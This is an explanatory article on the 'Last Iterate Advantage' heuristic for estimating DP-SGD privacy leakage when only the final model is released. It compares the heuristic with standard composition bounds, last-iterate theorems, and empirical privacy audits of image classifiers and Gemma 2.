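# "The Last Iterate Advantage": a heuristic estimate of privacy leakage from DP-SGD

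## What does DP-SGD guarantee, and what might change if only the final model is released?

Machine learning models can leak information about their training data. For example, someone with access to a finished model can sometimes work out whether a particular medical record or private message was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. Differential privacy is the standard way to limit this leakage mathematically, and DP-SGD, a noisy version of the usual training procedure, is the most common way to train a model with this guarantee. The privacy figure that developers report for DP-SGD is based on the pessimistic assumption that the attacker has the model from every step of training, but developers usually release only the final model. *The Last Iterate Advantage*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a quick way to estimate leakage in that more common case.

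### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomized algorithm. One run uses a dataset D and the other uses D′, which is D with a single example added or removed. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a survey of methods for testing such algorithms, give the usual definition. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

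Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a training algorithm, the output is whatever the developer releases. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in a million.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows, because ε is an exponent. Leaving δ aside, the presence of one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.7 at ε = 1, and by about 3,000 at ε = 8. An attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that the example was or was not in the data can become at most 73% confident either way at ε = 1, but 99.97% confident at ε = 8. If the attacker tolerates only one false alarm in 10,000, the attack can detect fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the examples that were in the data at ε = 1, and about 30% of them at ε = 8. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, described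 an ε of about 0.1 as a common choice. Deep learning papers now often report far larger values, which are hard to defend from the definition alone.

Some of the theorems discussed below apply to replacing one example with another, instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so ε is typically about twice as large under that convention, and values of ε from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

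### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, computes for each the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the model's loss on that example rises fastest), and moves the model a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, in the form that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, alters this in three places. The algorithm includes each example in the batch independently with probability q, so the size of the batch varies. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed clipping length. Finally, it sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum before updating the model. With the clipping length as the unit, step t is

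m_t = m_{t−1} − η · (Σ clip(g_i) + ξ_t), with ξ_t drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here m_t is the model after step t, η is the step size, g_i is the gradient of example i at the previous model, and σ is the noise level relative to the clipping length. The last iterate is m_T, the model after all T steps.

Clipping makes a guarantee possible because any example, however unusual, can shift the sum by at most one unit, and the noise blurs a shift of that size. In the worst case, an attacker who inspects a single step has a one-dimensional problem. The attacker sees a draw from N(0, σ²) if the example is not in the training data, and otherwise a draw from N(1, σ²) with probability q and from N(0, σ²) with probability 1 − q. A small q helps a good deal because the example is missing from most steps and the attacker does not know which ones.

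### Composition and the standard ε

Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each leaks a little information. Composition theorems bound the total leakage. The simplest adds up the ε of every step, while tighter ones give a total ε that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, T. Software libraries now compute the standard ε numerically from T, q, σ and δ.

The calculation covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model because the proof assumes the attacker knows m_{t−1} when it bounds the leakage from step t. It makes this assumption because the gradients at step t depend on m_{t−1}, which already contains information about the example from earlier steps. Given m_{t−1}, the only new information in m_t is that step's noisy sum, and the single-step bound holds for any value of m_{t−1}. Combining T such bounds limits what the whole sequence m_1, …, m_T reveals.

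The same limit holds when only m_T is released, because an attacker gains nothing from seeing fewer models, but it may be much too high. An attacker with the full sequence can subtract each model from the next and examine T noisy sums one at a time, while an attacker with only m_T sees those sums after training has mixed them together. The stronger attacker is realistic in some settings, such as federated learning, where many devices train a model jointly and exchange intermediate updates. In other settings, Annamalai and colleagues explain, researchers still assume that the attacker sees every model mainly because they lack a way to prove a general guarantee without that assumption.

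### How an audit works

A privacy audit starts from an attack instead of a proof. The auditor chooses an example, called a canary, whose presence the attack will try to detect. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh randomness each time, and computes a score for each model that should differ between the two groups, such as the model's loss on the canary. The auditor then compares each score to a threshold to guess whether the model was trained with the canary. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the canary that the attack flags as trained with it, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the attack misses.

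Differential privacy restricts how small both errors can be at once. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, every possible test satisfies

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Rearranging the second inequality gives ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR), so the error rates of a successful attack rule out any smaller ε. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the test flags 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. The FPR is 1% and the FNR is 80%, so with a negligible δ the formula gives a lower bound of ln 20, or about 3.0.

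Those rates come from a finite sample, so the attack may look stronger than it is by chance. Auditors therefore compute a confidence interval for each rate, commonly the Clopper-Pearson interval, and use the upper end for the FPR and the lower end for the detection rate. In this example, the 95% intervals allow an FPR as high as 1.8% and a detection rate as low as 17.6%, which lowers the estimate to about 2.3. This lower figure is called the empirical ε.

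The result also depends on what the auditor lets the attacker do and see. In an input-space attack, the canary is an ordinary training example, such as a mislabeled image. In a gradient-space attack, the auditor inserts a chosen gradient directly into the training steps, which gives the attacker more control than most real adversaries would have. The auditor also decides whether the attacker sees every intermediate model or only the last.

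A proof gives an upper bound on the leakage, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the standard analysis gives an ε of 8 and an audit gives 2, the true value could be anywhere in between. The proof may be loose, or the auditor may have missed a better attack, and it's impossible to tell which from these two numbers alone. The comparison is conclusive only when the empirical ε exceeds the proved one, which means the proof or the code contains a mistake.

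### What theorists have proved about the last iterate

One way to narrow the gap is to prove a smaller upper bound for m_T alone. Feldman and colleagues considered two training runs that start a distance d apart and then apply identical updates, each followed by fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If no update moves two points further apart, the noise accumulates while the initial distance does not grow. After T steps, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two final models (a measure of how distinguishable they are, which converts into ε and δ) is at most αd²/(2Tσ²). Gradient steps meet this condition when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth (its gradient changes at a bounded rate) and the step size is small enough. Under these conditions, in a single pass over n examples, the first example used has only 1/n of the privacy loss of the last.

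Over many passes, bounds of this type still grew without limit. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the growth stops if training also confines the parameters to a region of diameter D. For small ε, and up to a constant factor, their bound is

ε ≲ (L / nσ) · √( min{T, Dn/(Lη)} · ln(1/δ) ),

where L is the largest possible gradient length and σ is, in their notation, the noise on the average gradient of a batch. The bound rises with T as composition would have it, and goes flat once T reaches Dn/(Lη). That threshold is roughly the time that two runs differing in one example need to drift to opposite ends of the region. The proof applies composition only to the final stretch of training. Whatever happened earlier, the two runs are at most D apart when that stretch begins, and its noise masks the difference. Altschuler and Talwar also proved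 a matching lower bound for a wide range of settings, so the plateau is real and could not be much lower.

Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, used a different method to derive a bound on privacy loss that also plateaus. They extended a 2021 result, which they had proved with Rishav Chourasia, from training on the full dataset at every step to training on mini-batches. Their theorem does not require a bounded region, but it does require strongly convex losses, which curve upward at a fixed minimum rate or faster in every direction.

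The plateau can come very late. With 50,000 examples and a region that 100 steps of maximum length would cross, Altschuler and Talwar's threshold is on the order of 5 million steps, or 50,000 passes through the data at 500 examples per batch. If the loss is strongly convex, the threshold is much lower because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

Deep networks are not convex, and later work tried to drop the convexity assumption. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) gives a converging bound for DP-SGD on a bounded region without assuming convexity or smoothness. When every step uses the full dataset, however, this bound is no better than the one that follows from the last step's noise and the size of the region. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) gives a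 better bound in that case. Instead of smoothness, it assumes Hölder-continuous gradients, meaning that the gradients at any two points x and y differ by at most L‖x − y‖^λ for some 0 < λ ≤ 1. Smoothness is the case λ = 1. The bound still requires a bounded region if the losses are not strongly convex, and it improves on composition only after a burn-in period, which is longer for non-convex losses.

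Chien and Li's formula for smooth losses indicates why deep networks remain difficult. Without convexity, each step can widen the gap between two runs by a factor of 1 + ηL, where L is now the smoothness constant. Because later noise has to mask a growing gap, its total effect is worth no more than 1/(2ηL) steps of noise, however long training continues. They acknowledge that such constants are large when a whole network is treated as a single vector of parameters. They estimated Hölder constants for a small two-layer network, but only as an illustration, and an estimated constant does not support a proved guarantee.

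More recent papers have extended the theory without closing this gap. In *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, Chien, Chen and Li (2025) study a training method that uses loss values instead of gradients. Other researchers have used this method to fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion parameters. Their bound also levels off, but Chien, Chen and Li write that it is not ready for language-model fine-tuning and that the earlier last-iterate theorems have the same problem. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) derive precise figures instead of bounds, but only for regularized linear regression in a single pass without clipping. They also rely on a conjecture to connect their approximation to the actual algorithm.

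Any theorem that gives a better guarantee for releasing only the last iterate must exclude some losses, because *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs one for which the last iterate leaks as much as the full sequence. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) suggests that in non-convex training, any privacy gain may require batches that are small relative to the noise. None of the positive results above yields a useful ε for an ordinary deep network.

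Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and eight coauthors at Google DeepMind asked whether a developer could estimate, before training, how much a network trained with DP-SGD reveals in practice when the attacker sees only the final model. They posted *The Last Iterate Advantage* as a preprint in October 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. Their heuristic ε is a third kind of evidence, alongside proofs and audits. It depends only on T, q, σ and δ, and it is exact if every loss function is linear, which is not true of neural networks. Steinke and his coauthors propose it as a target that auditors should try to exceed and theorists should try to match, not as a replacement for a rigorous bound.

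## How does the heuristic turn a linear loss into a privacy figure?

A loss is linear if its value at model m is ⟨α, m⟩ + β for some fixed vector α and number β, so its gradient is α everywhere. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *The Last Iterate Advantage* because training then reduces to a single random number, and they can calculate exactly how much that number reveals about the canary.

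### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper compares two distributions,

P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) and Q = N(0, σ²T).

A draw from Q is the noise of all T training steps added together. A draw from P is the same noise plus the number of steps whose batch included the canary. If every example's loss is linear, and any regularizer (a penalty on the parameters that does not depend on the data) is linear too, then detecting the canary from the final model is never easier than telling whether a draw came from P or Q.

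The theorem measures the difficulty of that task with the hockey-stick divergence,

H_ε(P, Q) = sup over S of [P(S) − e^ε · Q(S)].

In words, this is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of outcomes S under P exceeds e^ε times its probability under Q. It is the definition of differential privacy rearranged, since the (ε, δ) inequality holds for every S exactly when the divergence is at most δ. The inequality must hold in both directions, so

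δ(ε) = max{ H_ε(P, Q), H_ε(Q, P) }.

This gives a δ for each ε, but developers usually choose δ first and want the matching ε. The heuristic ε is the smallest ε for which δ(ε) is no larger than the chosen δ. Because δ(ε) falls as ε rises, a computer can find this value by bisection.

The supremum looks hard to evaluate but has a simple solution. In an earlier textbook chapter, Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes the privacy loss of an outcome, which is the logarithm of its probability density under P divided by its density under Q. A positive loss favors P, and a larger loss is stronger evidence. The best S consists of all outcomes whose privacy loss exceeds ε. For Theorem 1 the ratio of densities at a point x is

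P(x)/Q(x) = Σ_k C(T, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(T−k) · exp( (2kx − k²) / (2σ²T) ),

where k runs from 0 to T and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. (Appendix A.1 of the paper has (1 − q)^k in place of (1 − q)^(T−k), which is a misprint.) The ratio increases with x, so the best S is everything above some cutoff x*, and

H_ε(P, Q) = Σ_k C(T, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(T−k) · Φ( (k − x*) / (σ√T) ) − e^ε · Φ( −x* / (σ√T) ),

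where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other direction works the same way, with outcomes below a cutoff.

### Why it holds

The gradient of a linear loss is the same vector α at every model, and clipping a constant vector gives a constant vector. Write g_i for the clipped gradient of example i, N_i for the number of batches that contained it, and r for the regularizer's gradient. The T updates then add up to

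m_T = m_0 − η · ( Σ_i N_i g_i + T·r + Z ), with Z drawn from N(0, σ²T·I).

The attacker is assumed to know the starting model m_0, the step size η, the regularizer and every example except the canary. In the proof, the attacker can also be given the number of times each of the other examples was sampled. An attacker would not normally know these counts, but extra information never makes an attack weaker, and the counts contain no information about the canary because DP-SGD samples each example independently. The attacker can then subtract everything except the canary's contribution and the noise, which leaves N·g + Z if the canary was in the data and Z if it was not, where g is the canary's clipped gradient, N is the number of times it was sampled and Z is the noise.

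This is still a vector with as many coordinates as the model has parameters, possibly billions. However, the noise is independent in every direction and the canary moves the model only along g, so the attacker can discard the other directions, which contain only noise. The worst case is a g of the full clipping length, 1, because a shorter gradient has the same effect as more noise. The canary has T independent chances to enter a batch, each with probability q, so N follows the Binomial(T, q) distribution. The result is exactly P and Q, which don't depend on the step size, the starting model or the number of parameters.

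The bound is also tight in the worst case over linear losses. If the canary's gradient has length 1 and all the other gradients are zero, the final model gives the attacker a draw from P or from Q, so no smaller δ would be valid. In a particular linear problem the leakage may be lower, because an attacker who does not know the batches also faces random contributions from the other examples.

### A worked comparison with composition

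The formula is easier to interpret when T is large. The binomial count is then roughly normal, with mean Tq and variance Tq(1 − q), and P and Q are approximately two bell curves. Their centers are Tq apart and the noise has standard deviation σ√T, so the separation in units of the noise is

μ = q√T / σ.

For two normal curves of equal width with separation μ, Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the conversion

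δ(ε) = Φ( −ε/μ + μ/2 ) − e^ε · Φ( −ε/μ − μ/2 ).

At δ = 10⁻⁶, a separation of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.9.

The standard ε has a similar approximation. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved a central limit theorem for privacy: a long sequence of steps that each leak very little is, in total, about as revealing as one comparison between two normal curves. Bu and colleagues applied this to DP-SGD and found a separation of

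μ = q√( T(e^(1/σ²) − 1) ).

The table compares the two analyses at q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for three settings, each with q√T/σ = 1. All figures are Gaussian approximations.

| Noise level σ | Steps T | Heuristic ε | Standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 5.4 | about 23 |

The heuristic ε rises slightly, only because the canary's count is random, which widens P a little, while the standard ε more than quadruples. When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so the two separations are nearly equal. When σ is small, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is much larger than 1/σ², so the separations differ widely.

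An attacker who has every model can look for individual steps that stand out. At σ = 0.5, including the canary in a batch shifts that step's sum by two standard deviations of the noise. Over 2,500 steps, the attacker would expect 0.08 steps without the canary, and about 0.65 with it, to have a noisy sum above 2 in the canary's direction after subtracting the other examples. Finding even one such step is therefore substantial evidence that the canary was used. An attacker with only the final model has just the total of all 2,500 steps, where one unusual value is hard to detect. The canary adds about 25 to that total, which is about one standard deviation of the total's noise.

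The gap has no upper limit. In one comparison, Steinke and colleagues hold Tq at 1 and Tσ² at 25 as T grows, which spreads the same total noise over more steps. The heuristic ε settles at about 1.3 for δ = 10⁻⁶. But by T = 1,000, σ is only 0.16, so the canary shifts any step it enters by more than six standard deviations, and an attacker with all the intermediate models would almost certainly notice.

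The Gaussian approximation is accurate enough to show these trends but not to certify a model's privacy. Bu and colleagues checked it numerically at σ = 1.1 and found close agreement after one pass through the data. In *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) gave an example, with σ = 0.8 and q = 0.001, where it significantly understates the standard ε. Open-source software can compute both the standard ε and the heuristic ε without this approximation.

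The heuristic ε never exceeds the standard ε, because an adversary who sees every step can add the steps up to get the final model. The two are equal when there is only one step (T = 1), since there are no intermediate models to hide.

### When every step uses the full dataset

The two analyses also agree if q = 1, for any number of steps. The canary is then in every batch, so its count is always T and P is N(T, σ²T). Steinke shows that the privacy loss between two normal distributions with the same variance is itself normal, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where ρ is the squared distance between the centers divided by twice the variance. For the final model, ρ = T²/(2σ²T) = T/(2σ²). For an attacker who sees every model, each step contributes 1/(2σ²), and the T steps add up to the same total. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) explains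 that the Gaussian calculation is exact for repeated Gaussian noise and becomes approximate only with mechanisms such as random sampling.

Intuitively, if a canary shifts every step by the same amount, the attacker has no pattern to find among the steps, so the total contains all the useful information. Random sampling creates a pattern because only some steps contain the canary.

Composition gives a valid upper bound for any loss, and at q = 1 a linear loss reaches it. Linear losses are therefore the worst case for full-batch training, so the heuristic ε is a proved guarantee in that setting, even for a deep neural network. This also means that hiding the intermediate models cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

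*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* found the same thing on real networks. The auditors chose one parameter at random and, in each of 250 steps, inserted a gradient of the full clipping length along it. They then checked how far that parameter had moved by the end of training. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the empirical ε matched the standard ε. The real gradients barely interfered because they were spread over so many parameters. A network with 68 parameters was harder to audit this way, but the auditors got a nearly tight result by first simulating the training and choosing the parameter that moved least.

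The match disappeared when the gradient was inserted only every 5th or 25th step and training ran 5 or 25 times as long. The standard ε stayed the same because the number of insertions had not changed, but the attack became weaker as the insertions became rarer. The linear calculation predicts this. With 250 insertions, one every k steps, the canary still contributes 250 while the noise grows by a factor of √k, so the separation shrinks by a factor of √5 when k = 5 and 5 when k = 25.

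### The full-batch baseline

As a second comparison, Steinke and colleagues replace DP-SGD with a full-batch algorithm that has step size ηq and noise level σ/q. The average update and the amount of noise added to the model stay the same. This algorithm would take too much computation for most developers. With 50,000 examples and q = 0.01, each step would process all 50,000 instead of about 500. But its privacy is easy to calculate, because the separation is √T/(σ/q) = q√T/σ.

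That is the same expression as in the large-T approximation to the heuristic. The baseline fixes the canary's contribution at its average, qT, whereas the heuristic accounts for the chance that the canary was sampled more or less often. The baseline is 4.9 in all three settings of the table. It is usually, but not always, below the heuristic ε.

### More steps can mean less leakage

The difference between the baseline and the heuristic is greatest when T is small. In this range, the heuristic ε can fall as steps are added, whereas the standard ε can only rise. With q = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, direct calculation from Theorem 1 gives a heuristic ε of about 4.3 after one step, 1.1 after 10, 1.3 after 100 and 5.4 after 2,500.

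In a single step, the canary has a 1% chance of entering the batch, and if it does, it stands out by two standard deviations. That 1% chance is far larger than a δ of one in a million, so this event dominates the result. The full-batch baseline gives only about 0.07 because it replaces a small chance of a large shift with a tiny shift that is certain. After 10 steps, the canary has most likely appeared once or not at all, but noise from the other steps has tripled the standard deviation, so one appearance is much harder to detect. Over a long run, the average number of appearances grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the noise grows only with √T, so the leakage increases again.

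The heuristic's estimate then increases without limit, unlike Altschuler and Talwar's bound, because the canary pushes the model in the same direction throughout training and the model isn't confined to a bounded region. For very long training on a convex problem, the heuristic may estimate more leakage than a proved bound allows.

### Why choose linear losses?

A linear loss has no minimum, so nobody would train a model on one, but it is useful for modeling a strong attack. Steinke and colleagues observed that the strongest known audits use canaries whose gradients stay the same throughout training and do not depend on the gradients of the other examples. Linear losses guarantee both properties. The heuristic therefore in effect calculates how well the best current type of attack could do under ideal conditions, with no interference from the other data.

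"The Last Iterate Advantage" proves the guarantee only for linear losses, and argues that the same ε is still a good approximation in most cases where the losses are not linear. For q < 1, no theorem bounds the error of this approximation for a neural network.

The linear model's main omission is feedback. In a real network, a canary in an early batch changes the model slightly, which changes the gradients of every other example from then on. Those later gradients may erase the canary's effect, making the heuristic ε too high. They may also preserve or reinforce it, making the heuristic ε too low, as in the counterexamples that Steinke and colleagues constructed.

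## Do attacks on trained models stay below the heuristic?

Steinke and colleagues attacked image classifiers and language models they had trained with DP-SGD. Except in the counterexamples they built on purpose, the empirical ε was always below the heuristic ε, usually far below. Several later audits have measured more leakage, but in settings that don't allow a direct comparison.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

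The main target was a WideResNet, a common image classifier, which reached 79% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For each attack, Steinke and colleagues trained 512 models with the canary and 512 without it, though an appendix gives 1,000 of each. The attacker knew q and T but received only the final model. The paper's experiments took roughly 60,000 GPU-hours, which is partly why a formula that needs no training would be useful.

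In the gradient-space attacks, the canary was a gradient that pointed along a single parameter, and the attacker measured how far the final model had moved in that direction. When the other training examples were real photographs, the attack's empirical ε was well below the heuristic ε, although similar attacks had nearly matched the standard ε in earlier audits that used every intermediate model.

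The input-space attacks used canaries such as mislabeled images and scored each canary by the final model's loss on it. On real photographs, these attacks did better than the gradient-space attacks, and they did better still when all the other training images were blank. Even so, they stayed below the heuristic ε.

Earlier audits had found gradient-space attacks to be stronger, as expected, since they give the attacker more control. Steinke and colleagues attribute the reversal to the information each attack needs. Gradient-space attacks had relied on examining each update separately, which is impossible with only the final model. An input-space attack uses only the final model's loss, so hiding the earlier models does not weaken it.

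The empirical ε came closest to the heuristic ε in a gradient-space attack where every other example had a gradient of zero. This test required no gradient computation, so Steinke and colleagues could run it 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it. At both sampling rates they tried, q = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the two values were close except when there were very few steps. They attribute that discrepancy to sampling error.

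This result provides the least evidence about neural networks. The test used a constant canary gradient with zeros everywhere else, which is exactly the case in which Theorem 1 is tight, and it had no network whose later gradients could respond to the canary. The agreement therefore supports the calculation and the audit code, but not the use of a linear formula for nonlinear losses.

### Small batches and the standard advice

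Researchers usually recommend large batches for DP-SGD because the standard ε rises quickly at small batch sizes unless the developer adds more noise. Steinke and colleagues tested whether actual leakage follows the same pattern. They fixed the number of passes through the data at 60 for images and two for text, varied the batch size, and chose σ to keep the heuristic ε roughly constant. Since the heuristic depends mainly on q√T/σ, and qT is fixed, σ has to scale with the square root of the batch size, so reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 256 cuts σ to about a quarter.

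The text experiments fine-tuned Gemma 2, Google's open language model, on PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Researchers know less about designing canaries for language models than for image classifiers. Gemma 2's vocabulary contains many tokens (words or pieces of words) that never appear in PersonaChat, so Steinke and colleagues built canaries from those. The attacker then compared the model's internal vectors for these tokens before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary examples don't contain the tokens, so a large change in these tokens' vectors suggests that the canary was in the data. The audit used 128 models fine-tuned with the canary and 128 without it.

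| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Empirical ε | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 79.5% accuracy |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% accuracy |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% accuracy |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | perplexity 24.3 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | perplexity 24.2 |
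| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | perplexity 24.8 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Performance and empirical ε barely changed with batch size, while the standard ε rose steeply. Steinke and colleagues conclude that large batches may be unnecessary for privacy. This matters most for large models, because big batches slow their training.

The heuristic column is flat because the noise was chosen to keep the heuristic ε constant. The flat empirical column is a real finding, but it comes from only three batch sizes per model and from attacks that recovered only a quarter to a third of the heuristic ε. A better attack might exploit the lower noise at small batch sizes. A developer who relied on this result to train with smaller batches would also give up a great deal of proved protection. For Gemma 2 with a batch size of 2,048, the proved limit on how much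 one example can multiply the probability of an outcome is about 3,000. With a batch size of 512, the limit rises to about 200 billion.

### A ceiling more than a prediction

Steinke and colleagues describe the heuristic as "predictive" of audit results and suggest using it before training, for example when choosing hyperparameters. In the table, however, it is about three to four times the measured value. They also held the heuristic nearly constant, so the table can't show whether measured leakage rises and falls with it. The results support a weaker claim, that these attacks measured no more leakage than the heuristic estimated.

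Attack results below the heuristic support it only if the audit could have reported a higher value. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, point out that direct counting limits how much leakage an audit can report. If an auditor trains k models with the canary and k without it, and the attack detects every canary with a single false alarm, the estimate is only ln k. For k = 512, that is 6.2 before accounting for chance. Even with no false alarms, 95% confidence intervals would reduce the estimate to about 4.9. Direct counting therefore could not have given an estimate above the heuristic ε of the CIFAR-10 models, even for a perfect attack.

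For those models, Steinke and colleagues used Nasr and colleagues' 2023 parametric method, which doesn't have this limit. The attacker knows q and T, so σ is the only unknown. Each value of σ restricts how low the false-positive and false-negative rates can be together. If the attack does better than some σ allows, the auditor rules out that value and all larger ones, and the largest remaining σ determines the empirical ε. The method uses error rates measurable with a few hundred models to draw conclusions about events too rare to observe.

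A common version of this approach assumes that the attack is as hard as telling apart two normal curves of equal width. In the earlier example of an audit with 1,000 models on each side, direct counting gave an empirical ε of 2.3. Under this assumption, the same counts give an empirical ε of about 5.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

More than half of that figure comes from the assumption, which Modi and colleagues show can fail when training samples its batches and when the developer hides intermediate results. In their example, the output without the canary is a draw from N(0, 1). With the canary, it is a draw from N(0, 1) or N(1, 1) with equal probability. For very low outputs, the density with the canary divided by the density without it approaches one half. That ratio would approach zero for two shifted normal curves, so no such pair fits the example. The method Steinke and colleagues used accounts for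 q, which addresses the sampling problem but not necessarily the problem of hidden intermediate results.

Auditors also often inflate their estimates by trying many score thresholds and reporting the best result from the same models. They can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of models and measuring the error rates on another. When Modi and colleagues did this, their estimates for ordinary DP-SGD often fell by a factor of 3 to 10. One audit used 400 models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proved ε of 10. Without separate models for choosing the threshold, the Gaussian method gave an estimate of 3.71 and direct counting gave 1.07. When half the models were set aside to choose the threshold, direct counting gave 0.18.

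Such conventions tend to raise the empirical ε, which makes it more notable that the attacks stayed below the heuristic. But because the estimate can range from 0.18 to 3.71 for the same models, we can learn little from it about how far the true leakage is below the heuristic.

### Stronger attacks

The measured values may also be low because the attacks were weak. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained higher values with a stronger attack that changed only the model's initial parameters. They first trained the model without privacy on similar data, which is allowed because a DP guarantee holds for any initial parameters. Ordinary examples then had small gradients, so they interfered less with the canary.

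At a proved ε of 10, random starting parameters gave an empirical ε of 3.41 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. The prepared starting parameters raised these to 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With a training set of 1,000 examples, they gave 7.21 and 6.95. On MNIST, five passes of preparation reduced the average length of the clipped gradients from 1.00 to 0.51.

The 7.21 can't be compared with the heuristic ε of 6.34 in the table above because the training settings were different. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the full dataset at every step, with 100 steps for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. If δ was 10⁻⁵, a proved ε of 10 implies a σ of about 5 for MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10. At q = 1, the heuristic ε equals the standard ε, so it was also 10, and the attacks reached about 70% of it. They left sampled batches to future work, so their attack has not been tested in the setting where the heuristic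 gives a smaller ε than the standard analysis.

Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Membership*, did audit final models trained with sampled batches, and some of their estimates exceeded the standard ε for adding or removing an example, and therefore the corresponding heuristic ε too. However, their attacks detect the replacement of an example, not its addition or removal, so the heuristic doesn't cover them. The result still matters to anyone who wants to hide a label or another attribute of a person the attacker already knows is in the data, because the heuristic ε would overstate that protection.

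Pradhan and colleagues also found that audits need more training runs as q falls. At q = 0.0625, some estimates were still rising after 2,500 runs. A batch of 256 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives a q of about 0.005, and Steinke and colleagues trained about 1,000 models per attack. The low empirical values that Steinke and colleagues report at small batch sizes may therefore partly reflect too few runs.

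To save computation, some auditors put many canaries into a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds up the noisy gradients from all the steps along each canary's direction. Under the paper's model, the total has the same distributions as P and Q in Theorem 1, apart from a change of scale. The method gave an empirical ε of about 6.7 on CIFAR-10 at a proved ε of 8, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier single-run methods. This suggests that the effects of a constant canary gradient accumulate in a real network much as the linear model assumes. But the method is poorly suited to finding violations of the heuristic, because it measures the linear case and would not be expected to find more leakage than that case allows.

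A low estimate from a single run is also weak evidence of privacy. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that even the best possible audit of this kind can miss the true ε, mainly because the canaries interfere with each other. In an extreme example, an algorithm outputs only whether the number of ones in its data is odd or even. Someone who knows every other entry can work out the last one exactly, but an auditor who has randomized all the entries at once can do no better than guess.

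### Different leakage with the same T, q and σ

Modi and colleagues also reduced measured leakage without changing the proved ε. Their version of DP-SGD scores each example, usually by the largest entry of its gradient. After each pass through MNIST or CIFAR-10, it drops the five highest-scoring examples in each class for the rest of training. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

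The standard proof still works because an example's score depends only on that example and the current model, and composition already covers an attacker who knows the current model. For any given model, examples shared by two neighboring datasets have the same scores in both, so removing the top scorers from each leaves datasets that still differ by at most one example. Every later step therefore satisfies the same bound as before.

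At a proved ε of 10, the filter lowered the empirical ε for a blank-image canary on MNIST from 3.71 to 0. For a mislabeled MNIST image, the estimate fell from 2.45 to 0.69. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 2.93 to 0 for a canary constructed along the direction in which the training images vary least. Test accuracy usually fell by 1.5 percentage points or less, but in one case, on a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that would evade the filter while remaining detectable, but the filter caught it well before training ended.

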